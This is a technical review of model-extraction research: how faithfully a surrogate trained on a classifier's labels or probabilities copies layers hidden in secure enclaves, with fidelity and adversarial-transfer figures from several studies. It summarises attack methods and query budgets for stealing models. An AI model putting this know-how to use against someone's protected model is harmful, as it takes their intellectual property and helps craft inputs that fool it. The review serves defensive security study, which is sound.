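# How faithfully label-only distillation copies neural network layers held in secure hardware

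## Secure hardware, soft and hard outputs, and how fidelity is measured

A classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one class from a fixed list. Training a good one takes money, data and labour, so companies tend to treat the finished weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as valuable property. But many of these networks run on other people's phones and laptops, and whoever controls the device can read the weights from its memory. One defence is to keep part of the network, often its last layers, inside secure hardware that outputs only a label, the name of the chosen class. The device's owner can still feed in inputs, record the labels and train a second network on the resulting pairs. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. How well the secure hardware protects the original network depends largely on how closely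 the second network matches it.

This report calls the original the protected network and the copy the surrogate. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and a copier uses it on someone else's model without permission.

### Why designers split the network

Developers put networks on users' devices to respond faster, use less bandwidth and comply with rules that restrict sending medical or financial data to a server, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026). The review covers 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers deal with theft of intellectual property.

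The usual hardware defence is a secure enclave, an isolated area of the processor whose contents even the operating system cannot read. Intel's version is called SGX, and small devices commonly use Arm's TrustZone. The simplest design, whole-model shielding, puts every layer in the enclave and returns only labels. Papers often call this the "black-box" setting.

Running a whole model inside an enclave is slow. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) timed three image classifiers on a desktop computer with SGX and a graphics processor (GPU), and the unshielded versions ran roughly 37 to 75 times as fast as the fully shielded ones. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that enclaves on ordinary processors multiply matrices much more slowly than a GPU, and that moving data in and out of them takes extra time.

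Memory is the other constraint. In *eNNclave*, Schlögl and Böhme (2020) could use about 120 MB of the 128 MB of SGX memory. That holds some 31 million weights at ordinary precision, too few for the VGG-19 image network they used, which has 41 million. The phone-class board in *DarkneTZ* (2020), by Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, offered 16 MiB. Newer enclaves have far more memory, but Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet* that most of them are in cloud servers, not phones or laptops.

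So designers compromise. A shielded block runs in the enclave, and an exposed part runs on the GPU, where the owner can read everything. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published schemes into five types, according to what goes into the enclave:

- the last layers;
- the first layers;
- the weights with the largest values;
- some randomly chosen middle layers;
- only the non-linear operations, while the GPU handles disguised versions of the remaining weights.

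Mao and colleagues extend the disguise by having the enclave scramble all the weights once. The GPU then computes on the scrambled network, and the enclave handles only the input and the final result.

The argument for shielding the last layers is that they learn what is specific to the task, while the early layers of an image network learn general features such as colours. Mo and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Earlier work had found that the last layer reveals the most about this. When they hid only the output layer, the attack did no better than guessing, and the processor time for one answer rose by about 3%. Filling the enclave with as many layers as it could hold raised the time for a one-off answer up to tenfold, mostly because of start-up time. This is good evidence that hiding the output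 layer protects against membership inference, but the experiment did not test whether it prevents copying.

Schlögl and Böhme start from transfer learning, in which a developer takes a freely available pre-trained network, the public backbone, and trains new last layers for a specific task. If the backbone's weights stay frozen, only the new layers contain anything secret. The last layers also produce the network's confidence scores, so a designer who wants to withhold those scores has to shield these layers.

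As a reason to withhold the scores, Schlögl and Böhme cite an earlier experiment in which returning only the label cut the accuracy of a membership inference attack from 92% to 66%. This again benefits the people in the training data, but it does not establish whether withholding the scores also slows someone copying the model.

### One photograph, from camera to label

For example, one of Schlögl and Böhme's test networks uses a public VGG-16 backbone and private last layers to recognise indoor scenes, such as kitchens or offices.

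| Step | Where it happens | What the device's owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph becomes a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each | Ordinary memory | Every value, and the owner can change any of them |
| Five blocks of layers turn the grid into 25,088 feature values | GPU | Every weight and every intermediate value (activation) |
| The feature values cross into the enclave | A copy from ordinary memory | Exactly what goes in |
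| The last layers compute a score for each class and pick the highest | Enclave | Nothing of the computation; only the layout of the layers, because the enclave's code is not secret and its weights are |
| The label comes back | Ordinary memory | The label |

Mo and colleagues' system follows the same steps until the last, where it returns the final layer's normalised outputs. These may be more than a label, although later work tests the design as if it returned only a label.

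The owner is in a stronger position than a customer of an online service. The owner controls what reaches the enclave's entry point and can send feature values that don't come from any photograph. No server counts the queries either, and Schlögl and Böhme concede that the developer can't meter use unless the enclave keeps its own counter. A surrogate's fidelity means little unless the query budget (the number of inputs for which the copier obtains an answer) is also reported, and papers differ widely on how large a budget to grant. Mao and colleagues allow any number of queries on any inputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues, in their main experiments, allow fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples.

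This work assumes that the enclave is secure and that the defence need not prevent a surrogate from learning through the labels. Schlögl and Böhme leave out side channels (leaks through timing, memory caches and the like), as do Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat whole-model shielding as the best protection a split network can offer, and Mao and colleagues aim only to give the owner nothing beyond what whole-model shielding would reveal.

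### Do real apps return only labels?

Zhang and colleagues manually checked the outputs of 24 Android apps, the three most downloaded for each of eight tasks, such as text recognition, identity-card scanning and face recognition. The apps came from three app stores (Google Play, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant). They report that all 24 returned only the label and kept the confidence scores internal. The paper gives no date for the check, which must have taken place in 2023 or earlier.

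The list of 24 contains only 20 distinct names, because Luxand Face Recognition appears under three tasks, and PopFaces and Face Recognition Realtime appear under two each. Some of the outputs are only loosely "labels", since a text scanner returns text and a hand tracker returns positions. One entry under speech recognition is, judging by its name, a text-to-speech tool, which would have no class label to return.

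More importantly, the survey covers only what apps give their users. It makes label-only output look like a realistic assumption for popular apps of that time, but it did not examine whether any of them used an enclave. An app that never displays its scores may still leave them in ordinary memory, where the device's owner can read them.

### Logits, probabilities and labels

Take a network that sorts pictures into cat, fox and truck. For one picture its last layer produces three raw scores, called logits: 3 for cat, 2 for fox and 0 for truck. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

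softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which gives 70.5% cat, 25.9% fox and 3.5% truck. The argmax is the class with the largest value, which is cat in this example. A soft output is the full set of probabilities, or the logits used to compute them. A hard label is the argmax without any score.

A second picture has logits of 3 for cat, 0 for fox and 2 for truck. A third has 0.1, 0 and 0, which gives about 36% cat and 32% for each of the others. All three pictures get the hard label "cat", because the argmax keeps only the top class. The soft outputs also show that the first picture looks somewhat like a fox, that the second looks somewhat like a truck, and that the third is almost evenly split among the three classes.

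A rough count shows how much information is lost when a system returns only labels. A label from three classes carries at most 1.6 bits of information, and a label from a thousand classes about 10 bits. A soft output over a thousand classes contains 999 independent numbers, at whatever precision the system prints. A copier with only labels needs more inputs to make up the difference, because each label shows only which side of a boundary an input falls on. Some changes to a final layer never affect the labels, however many inputs the copier tries. For example, doubling every logit leaves every argmax unchanged.

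In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels of output: the label alone, the label with its score, the top few classes with their scores, the scores for all classes, and the raw logits. They expect a copier to do better at each successive level.

### Training on soft outputs and on labels

Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the target. The standard choice is cross-entropy. With *p* for the protected network's probabilities and *q* for the surrogate's:

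H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

When soft outputs are available, a copier usually first flattens both sets of probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature *T* greater than 1. At *T* = 2, the probabilities for the first cat picture become 54.7% cat, 33.1% fox and 12.2% truck, so the less likely classes count for more. A copier who sees only probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Jagielski and colleagues write it this way.

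Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, a paper on text models, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two flattened distributions. For a single classification it reads:

L_soft = T² · Σₖ pₖ⁽ᵀ⁾ log( pₖ⁽ᵀ⁾ / qₖ⁽ᵀ⁾ )

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the protected network, so minimising one minimises the other. The factor *T*² makes up for the smaller gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) at higher temperatures.

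With hard labels, the target puts 100% on the winning class *c* and zero on the rest. Every other term of the cross-entropy drops out:

L_hard = −log q_c, where c = argmaxₖ pₖ

Suppose that, for the first cat picture, surrogate A outputs 60% cat, 30% fox and 10% truck, while surrogate B outputs 60% cat, 10% fox and 30% truck. Their hard-label loss is identical, 0.51, because it depends only on the 60%. With soft outputs at *T* = 1, A's cross-entropy is 0.75, close to the minimum possible value of 0.71, while B's is 1.00. Training on the soft loss therefore pushes B to move probability from truck to fox.

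The soft loss is lowest when the surrogate's output matches the protected network's, with 70.5% on cat, whereas the hard loss keeps falling until the surrogate puts 100% on cat. The same happens with the picture that the protected network scored as nearly 50/50. Only labels for other, similar pictures can limit this overconfidence.

Jiang and colleagues use "distillation" only for training on soft outputs and "extraction" for training when only labels are available. The training is otherwise the same, so this report calls both distillation and states which outputs the copier had.

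### Accuracy, fidelity and transfer

Researchers use three measures of how good a surrogate is:

- **Accuracy** is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer.
- **Fidelity** is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the protected network give the same top answer, right or wrong.
- **Adversarial transfer** is the share of inputs crafted to fool the surrogate that also fool the protected network.

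*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) measures accuracy against the true labels and fidelity against the target model's answers. Transfer depends on how much the attacker may alter an input. Zhang and colleagues, who report transfer as the "attack success rate", cap the change to any input value at 0.03.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. Two models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 test inputs make 100 mistakes each. If they give the same wrong answers on the same inputs, they agree on all 1,000. If they fail on the same inputs but always give different wrong answers, they agree on 900. If they never fail on the same input, they disagree on 200 and agree on 800. Their fidelity can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on a little over 81% of inputs.

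High fidelity on an easy task can be misleading. Two models with accuracies *a* and *b* must agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the inputs, so two networks that are each 97% accurate agree at least 94% of the time, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. On such a task, the rate at which the surrogate repeats the protected network's mistakes is more informative. A fidelity of 100% is also not a realistic target, since even surrogates trained on full probabilities fall short of it.

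The right measure depends on the copier's goal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the copier wants the model's economic value, from reconnaissance, where the copier wants to prepare a further attack. Schlögl and Böhme's example of a commercial spam filter illustrates both. A rival firm that copies the filter to sell its own wants accuracy, and a surrogate that corrects some of the original's mistakes is a better product. A spammer wants messages that get past this particular filter, so the surrogate needs to reproduce its mistakes. Fidelity therefore matters to the spammer, though transfer measures the chance of success most directly. Someone who wants to study how the filter decides also needs fidelity, specifically on the kind of message under study, because a surrogate can agree with the original on everyday mail but disagree on unusual mail.

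Papers don't always lead with the measure a given reader needs. Zhang and colleagues report the surrogate's accuracy in their main text and put fidelity and transfer in an appendix. This arrangement suits a developer worried about a rival product better than one worried about spammers.

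## How closely a student copies a teacher when it sees full probabilities

A surrogate trained on labels alone will disagree with the protected network on some inputs, but the missing probabilities are only one possible reason. To isolate their effect, we need to compare it with a surrogate trained on full probabilities. Security researchers have built such surrogates to test attacks. Distillation researchers have built many more from their own networks, calling the original the teacher and the copy the student. In both fields, students trained on full probabilities still disagree with the teacher on from 1% to more than 20% of test inputs.

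### Functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues (2020) rank accuracy and fidelity below two more demanding goals. One is exact extraction, in which the surrogate has the same weights as the protected network. For many common networks this is impossible from outputs alone, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a ReLU neuron leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its bias and all its incoming weights while halving all its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs.

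Functional equivalence requires identical outputs on every possible input, but not identical weights. A functionally equivalent surrogate therefore has 100% fidelity on any set of inputs, while one that matches the original on every test photograph may still differ on other inputs.

Even a copier who sees the logits sometimes cannot feasibly achieve functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks with 3*k* neurons whose output is nonzero on at most a fraction *p*⁻ᵏ of all inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. To learn what such a network does, the copier has to find those inputs, which takes on the order of *p*ᵏ queries. With 8-bit pixels (*p* = 256) and 30 neurons (*k* = 10), that is about 10²⁴ queries. Useful classifiers don't look like this, so the proof describes a worst case. Experiments are needed to measure how closely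 a surrogate can match a real classifier.

### The value of full probabilities on ImageNet

In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. It had 193 million weights and an accuracy of 84.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They queried the classifier for its probabilities on either all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs or a tenth of them. The surrogates were ResNets, a common family of image networks, with 50 or 200 layers. For comparison, they trained the same surrogates on ImageNet's own labels, without any queries.

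The table gives top-5 fidelity in per cent. By analogy with top-5 accuracy, this is presumably how often the protected network's prediction is among the surrogate's top five predictions, which would make it more lenient than ordinary fidelity.

| Surrogate | Photographs used | ImageNet labels, no queries | All 1,000 probabilities | Five highest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 82.95 | 84.18 | 84.52 |
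| ResNet-200 | 10% | 84.96 | 86.36 | 86.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.93 | 94.64 | 94.87 |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 95.11 | 96.24 | 95.85 |

Querying the protected network raised fidelity by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. Surrogates that made no queries already had most of the agreement, because they learned the same task as the protected network. Using all the photographs instead of a tenth of them raised fidelity much more, by about ten points.

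Hiding 995 of the 1,000 probabilities made almost no difference, and in three of the four rows the surrogate with less information did slightly better. Hiding the remaining five could do more harm, because they still show how confident the network is and which classes it treats as similar. This comparison doesn't test that, since none of the surrogates trained on the protected network's own hard labels. The labels in the ImageNet column came from the dataset.

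On smaller tasks, the copier gained more from unlabelled pictures than from extra queries. Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch, a method in which the surrogate also trains on labels it predicts for pictures the copier hasn't queried, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With 250 queries, MixMatch reached 88.8% fidelity, compared with 53.6% for a surrogate trained only on the queried pictures. With 4,000 queries, the figures were 94.0% and 87.4%.

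This copier had a strong advantage because the unlabelled pictures were the protected network's own training set. Much of the 94.0% agreement also follows from both networks being accurate. The protected network was right on 95.75% of test pictures and the surrogate on 93.3%, so they had to agree on at least 89%.

### Repeating the same training run

A copier who repeats the developer's training exactly still ends up with a different network. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random batches, and some GPU operations give slightly different results between runs. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. They had the protected network label a training set, then trained ten surrogates on it in each of four conditions. The table shows percentage agreement on test pictures, adversarial examples (pictures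 altered to fool the protected network) and random noise.

| Randomness shared with the protected network | Test pictures | Adversarial examples | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and batch order | 93.7 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Batch order only | 93.2 | 65.4 | 60.2 |
| Starting weights only | 93.1 | 65.3 | 59.0 |
| Neither | 93.4 | 67.1 | 60.2 |

On ordinary pictures, sharing all the controllable randomness raised agreement by only 0.3 points, so GPU variation alone was enough to produce nearly the whole gap. On adversarial examples, sharing it raised agreement by 6.5 points, but more than a quarter of the answers still differed. Agreement was highest on the most typical pictures of each class, so a copier who cares about unusual inputs should expect lower agreement than the headline figure.

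Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a copier with the exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* repeats the figure as the highest such a copy reached, and cites limits of this kind as the reason for methods that recover the weights exactly. But 93.4% is the result for one small network trained one way. Jagielski and colleagues' 2019 paper also reports 97.6% fidelity on pictures of house numbers, and mentions a preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST itself in which fidelity rose from 95% to 96.5% when the copier could also query the protected network's gradients.

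It is also unclear whether the 93.4% measures agreement among the ten surrogates, as described in the paper's text, or fidelity to the protected network, as stated in the results caption. If two surrogates agree on 93.4% of pictures, their average fidelity could be as high as 96.7%, because only one of them has to differ from the protected network on each of the remaining 6.6%.

### Students large enough to match their teachers

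*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem without an attacker. The students trained only on the teacher's soft outputs, and in many tests the student had the same architecture as the teacher. Such a student has the capacity to match the teacher, because the teacher's own weights would be a perfect solution.

In an easy case, the student copied the teacher closely. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, trained on only 200 examples. The student saw the teacher's probabilities for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these characters, it agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits.

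The next test used a 56-layer ResNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes. No more photographs from the same source were available, so Stanton and colleagues enlarged it with pictures from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces new pictures resembling its training data. These pictures raised the student's fidelity, but it stayed below 80% even with the largest set.

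With few or no GAN pictures, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As more were added, it agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy dropped towards the teacher's. A student that outperforms its teacher can't be a perfect copy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks with averaged predictions, and so more accurate than a single student, extra pictures slightly raised both fidelity and accuracy.

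Other tasks and architectures gave similar results:

- On ImageNet, a 50-layer student agreed with a single teacher of the same design on 85.5% of test photographs, and with an ensemble of five on 88.4%.
- On film reviews that the networks sorted as positive or negative, agreement was 86.5% with a single teacher and 90.8% with five.
- On CIFAR-100, students of VGG-16 networks, an older design, never exceeded 85%, even with an ensemble of five as the teacher.

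Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that most papers on model extraction leave out. They distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained on the first teacher's outputs. Much of a fidelity score therefore reflects general competence at the task, as it did for the ImageNet surrogates built without queries.

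### Lack of data or a failure of optimisation?

Stanton and colleagues tested the two main explanations for the low agreement. The student may have seen too few of the teacher's answers to determine how the teacher behaves on other inputs, or training may fail to find weights that reproduce even the answers the student has seen.

To test whether a lack of data was limiting fidelity, the researchers trained students of a five-network CIFAR-100 ensemble on many kinds of altered pictures, including rotated, recoloured and blended ones. Blending pairs of pictures worked best, with 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. The researchers also tested whether students learn less from pictures the teacher had trained on, since a teacher is unusually confident about them. They split CIFAR-100 in half, trained the teacher on one half and distilled students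 on either half or both. Pictures new to the teacher raised fidelity a little, but the best result was only about 85%.

Students did not fully match their teachers even on the pictures they had trained on. A student trained with 50,000 GAN pictures agreed with its teacher on 95% of its own training data. With rotation, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement on the training data was only 60% for a single teacher. Missing data is unlikely to explain this, because the student had the teacher's full probabilities for all of those pictures.

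A simpler experiment with 20-layer networks looked for the cause. After 300 passes through the data, the student matched its teacher on 79% of the training pictures, and after 5,000 passes on 83.3%. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, made things worse. The researchers then started the student part of the way towards the teacher, mixing the teacher's final weights θ_t with random weights θ_r:

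θ_student = λ·θ_t + (1 − λ)·θ_r

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution and the student disagreed substantially with the teacher. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Good solutions therefore exist, but training reaches them only when it starts nearby. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights, as a well-informed copier might, didn't help, with 77.1% agreement on test pictures compared with 77.2% from a random start. Sharing only the starting weights also gained nothing on Fashion-MNIST.

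This is good evidence that optimisation is a major cause, though the data also matters. Students trained on the most heavily altered pictures agreed with the teacher least on their training data, but they agreed with it more often on test pictures than some students that fitted their training data better. A student can learn more about the teacher from more varied inputs, but they also make optimisation harder.

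### Students with more data than the teacher

CIFAR-100 is small, so Stanton and colleagues couldn't test a student with far more real data than its teacher had. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They used an extended CIFAR-10 with nearly six million synthetic pictures, training teachers on 60,000 of them and students on up to 20 times as many.

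As the dataset grew, the difference between fidelity on training pictures and on test pictures shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so 20 times the data would cut it to less than a quarter. But both converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. If the student matches the teacher as well on new pictures as on the ones it trained on, and still doesn't fully match it on either, more pictures of the same kind won't remove the remaining errors. This supports the explanation based on optimisation. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the training settings for these networks, and that the settings suited the small ones particularly badly, so better training might raise the final value.

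The study mainly examines students with less data than the teacher, as copiers usually have. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a network trained on the true labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and one trained on the teacher's soft outputs reached about 61%. With the whole set, the advantage shrank to two points. Replacing the soft outputs with the teacher's hard labels reduced the gain in accuracy, most of all when data was scarce.

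Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy also agreed most with the teacher. Stanton and colleagues had found the opposite when teacher and student were identical and had similar amounts of data. The results are compatible because a student with little data is much worse than its teacher, so moving closer to the teacher's answers almost always moves it closer to the right ones. A rival firm with few pictures can therefore pursue accuracy and fidelity together, and the two goals conflict only once the surrogate is about as good as the original.

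### Changing how the surrogate trains

If optimisation is the obstacle, changing how the surrogate trains should produce a better copy. Xiao, Hu and colleagues took this approach in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025). They began with ActiveThief, an established extraction method that selects informative queries from a pool of public pictures, and gave it the protected network's architecture (a ResNet), initial weights, training data (CIFAR) and training settings. The surrogate still reached only 94.25% fidelity, so its answer differed from the protected network's on about one test picture in 17. The paper reports this result in its introduction without describing the experiment in detail, but it is consistent with the earlier findings.

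Xiao and colleagues then made three changes that work with existing attacks, using a copier that saw full probabilities throughout. They used some queries to estimate weights of the protected network and started the surrogate from those estimates. They made each layer of the surrogate five times as wide, so that more of its neurons would begin close to a neuron they needed to match. Finally, they trained the finished surrogate further on all the answers they had collected.

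The best CIFAR-10 result came from combining these changes with DFME, an attack that generates its own query images. Fidelity rose from 91.35% to 98.99%, and adversarial transfer rose from 85.4% to 99.7%. The surrogate's accuracy was 90.13%, the same as the protected network's.

Most of Xiao and colleagues' improvement came from putting more neurons in each layer of the surrogate, which gave 97.9% on its own. The estimated starting weights alone gave 91.7%, hardly better than the unmodified attack. A deeper surrogate of comparable memory size gave only 82.8%, so the improvement didn't come simply from using a larger network. This helps explain why Stanton and colleagues gained only two or three points from doubling the number of layers in their students.

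The 98.99% also required 50 million queries, or 1,000 for every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set. This may be feasible on a phone with no query counter, but the operator of an online service would probably notice. With ActiveThief and a pool of 50,000 public pictures, the same three changes raised fidelity from 83.5% to 87.9%, though the improved version also had 20,000 extra queries. Better training narrows the gap considerably, but a large part of it remains with an ordinary number of queries.

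### How much disagreement is left

The table lists the disagreement that remained when the student or surrogate could see every probability.

| Task | What the copier had | Disagreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Stanton and colleagues) | Same small architecture, hundreds of thousands of inputs | Under 1% |
| CIFAR-10 (Xiao and colleagues) | Wider surrogate, 50 million queries | 1.0% |
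| CIFAR (Xiao and colleagues) | Architecture, initial weights, training data and settings | 5.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (Jagielski and colleagues) | Unlabelled training pictures, 4,000 queries | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (Xiao and colleagues) | Wider surrogate, public pictures | 12.1% |
| ImageNet (Stanton and colleagues) | Same architecture, single teacher | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (Stanton and colleagues) | Same architecture, GAN pictures, single teacher | Over 20% |

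The baseline depends on the task, the query budget and how the surrogate trains. A label-only surrogate with 80% fidelity on CIFAR-100 would have matched these full-probability students, so hiding the scores would not have made the copy any less faithful. On handwritten digits, 80% would be substantially lower fidelity than a student would reach with full probabilities.

A low baseline doesn't mean that hiding the scores protects the network. In the ImageNet experiment, a 200-layer surrogate trained on the whole dataset without any queries came within about one point of the surrogate that saw all the probabilities. A copier who already has good labelled data loses very little when the scores are hidden, but hiding them could matter much more to a copier who has only unlabelled pictures and depends on the protected network for every answer.

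## Image classifiers copied from probabilities and from labels alone

Measuring how much a surrogate loses by training on labels alone requires keeping the protected network, the attack and the query budget the same and changing only the output. Three studies of image classifiers do this or come close. Their label-only surrogates scored between 0.1 and 35.6 percentage points lower than those trained on probabilities.

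### A surrogate that starts from generated photographs

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used the smallest query budgets of the three. For each task, they generated 200,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, from prompts such as "a photo of a church". They first trained the surrogate on these pictures, using the class named in the prompt as the label, which took no queries. They then sent some of the pictures to the protected network, once each, and trained the surrogate further on the answers.

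With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on probabilities reached 88.8% accuracy and the one trained on labels alone reached 81.51%, a gap of 7.3 points. The protected network scored 93.9%. With 150,000 queries on CIFAR-100, the surrogates reached 72.3% and 60.51%, a gap of 11.8 points, and the protected network scored 79.89%.

Much of these surrogates' accuracy came from the image generator. Before any queries, the surrogate already scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10; 5,000 labels added about one percentage point, while 5,000 sets of probabilities added about eight. On CIFAR-100 it started at 45.5%, and labels added 15 points while probabilities added 27. Hiding the probabilities therefore removed nearly nine-tenths of the gain from queries on CIFAR-10 and a little under half on CIFAR-100.

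More labels made up for some of this. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 84.22% with 10,000 queries and to about 87.8% with 200,000, apparently from labels in both cases. That is still a point below what 5,000 sets of probabilities achieved, so on this task a copier with labels needed more than 40 times as many queries. (The paper's text also claims 87% for 5,000 queries, but this contradicts its own results table and doesn't fit the figure for 10,000.)

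The choice of surrogate mattered less than the type of output. Across five architectures, label-only accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 80.44% to 84.41%.

### Seventeen comparisons

The other two studies used very different queries. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) trained a generator network during the attack to make the query images, instead of giving the copier photographs. The attack took 2 million queries on the easier tasks and 20 million on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

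In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) tested attacks that used 50,000 queries each. The two strongest were versions of Knockoff Nets, which sends the protected network public photographs of things other than those it classifies. The surrogate had the same architecture and training settings as the protected network. *HODA* is the only one of the three studies that measured fidelity.

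The table gives all results in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. ImageNette, ImageSquawk, ImageFruit and ImageYellow are ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

| Study | Task (number of classes) | Query images | Queries | Measure | Probabilities | Labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10) | Diffusion model | 5,000 | Accuracy | 88.8 | 81.51 | 7.3 |
| | ImageNette (10) | Diffusion model | 1,000 | Accuracy | 83.9 | 69.97 | 13.9 |
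| | ImageFruit (10) | Diffusion model | 130 | Accuracy | 70.8 | 62.36 | 8.4 |
| | ImageYellow (10) | Diffusion model | 50 | Accuracy | 82.4 | 64.14 | 18.3 |
| | ImageSquawk (10) | Diffusion model | 30 | Accuracy | 83.6 | 73.64 | 10.0 |
| | CIFAR-100 (100) | Diffusion model | 150,000 | Accuracy | 72.3 | 60.51 | 11.8 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet (200) | Diffusion model | 200,000 | Accuracy | 58.5 | 45.97 | 12.5 |
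| Beetham and colleagues | MNIST, digits (10) | Synthetic | 2 million | Accuracy | 99.36 | 99.25 | 0.1 |
| | SVHN, house numbers (10) | Synthetic | 2 million | Accuracy | 95.72 | 95.43 | 0.3 |
| | GTSRB, traffic signs (43) | Synthetic | 2 million | Accuracy | 96.40 | 93.20 | 3.2 |
| | Fashion-MNIST, clothing (10) | Synthetic | 2 million | Accuracy | 91.17 | 80.53 | 10.6 |
| | CIFAR-10 (10) | Synthetic | 20 million | Accuracy | 91.34 | 78.72 | 12.6 |
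| | CIFAR-100 (100) | Synthetic | 20 million | Accuracy | 45.32 | 9.77 | 35.6 |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10) | CIFAR-100 photographs | 50,000 | Fidelity | 81.36 | 67.98 | 13.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 (10) | Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | Fidelity | 80.18 | 72.43 | 7.8 |
| | CIFAR-100 (100) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | Fidelity | 54.59 | 24.72 | 29.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 (100) | Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | Fidelity | 64.90 | 34.58 | 30.3 |

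Probabilities gave the better surrogate every time, but the size of the gap is less certain, partly because the loss usually has to change along with the output. Beetham and colleagues trained on the absolute difference between outputs when they had probabilities, and on cross-entropy when they had only labels. They also tried two losses for a label-only version of the older DFME attack. On CIFAR-10, this version reached 56.35% with cross-entropy and 68.40% with a loss that only requires the right class to lead by a margin. DFME reached 88.10% with probabilities, so the gap was about 32 or 20 points, depending on the loss.

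The results for the ImageNet subsets also need caution. Thirty queries over ten classes is three pictures per class, and it is hard to see how the scores for so few pictures could add ten points of accuracy. Without knowing how accurate the surrogates were on these tasks before any queries, we cannot tell how much the answers contributed.

Most of the table shows accuracy, but Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured both accuracy and fidelity. In all their attacks, the accuracy gap and the fidelity gap were within three points of each other. These surrogates were much less accurate than the protected network, so most of their agreement with it came from pictures that both got right. For surrogates this weak, an accuracy gap is a reasonable guide to the fidelity gap. It would be a worse guide for a surrogate about as accurate as the original, because the two networks could then differ mainly in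 their mistakes.

### Fooling the original through the surrogate

Adversarial attacks also transferred less well from the label-only surrogate to the protected network. Beetham and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 surrogates to craft altered pictures with PGD, an attack that changes a picture in several small steps, and changed each colour value by at most 3 out of 255. Pictures crafted on the surrogate trained on probabilities fooled the protected network 91.0% of the time, and those crafted on the label-only surrogate fooled it 62.2% of the time.

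They also trained a comparison network on the protected network's training data, without any queries. Pictures crafted on that network succeeded 55.0% of the time, so twenty million labels gave the copier only a modest advantage over someone who had the data but made no queries. The label-only version of DFME gave no advantage, with a success rate of 54.7%.

With a looser limit of 8/255 and 150,000 queries, Shi and colleagues found a similar drop in PGD's success rate on CIFAR-10, from 98.6% with probabilities to 66.8% with labels alone. The spammer trying to get past one particular filter would therefore have a harder time with labels, though succeeding in two out of three attempts may be enough.

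### Difficult inputs

An average over all test pictures can hide large differences between easy and difficult ones. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured difficulty by how late in training a picture's predicted label stopped changing. They saved a copy of the network after each of 100 passes through the training data and ran every test picture through all the copies. A picture's difficulty is the number of the first copy whose predicted label matches that of every later copy. This measure doesn't use the true label, so an easy picture can still be misclassified.

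The network rarely got easy pictures wrong. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified over 99% of the pictures whose label settled within the first 30 passes, but only about half of those whose label settled in the last ten. The difficult pictures were broadly the same across architectures.

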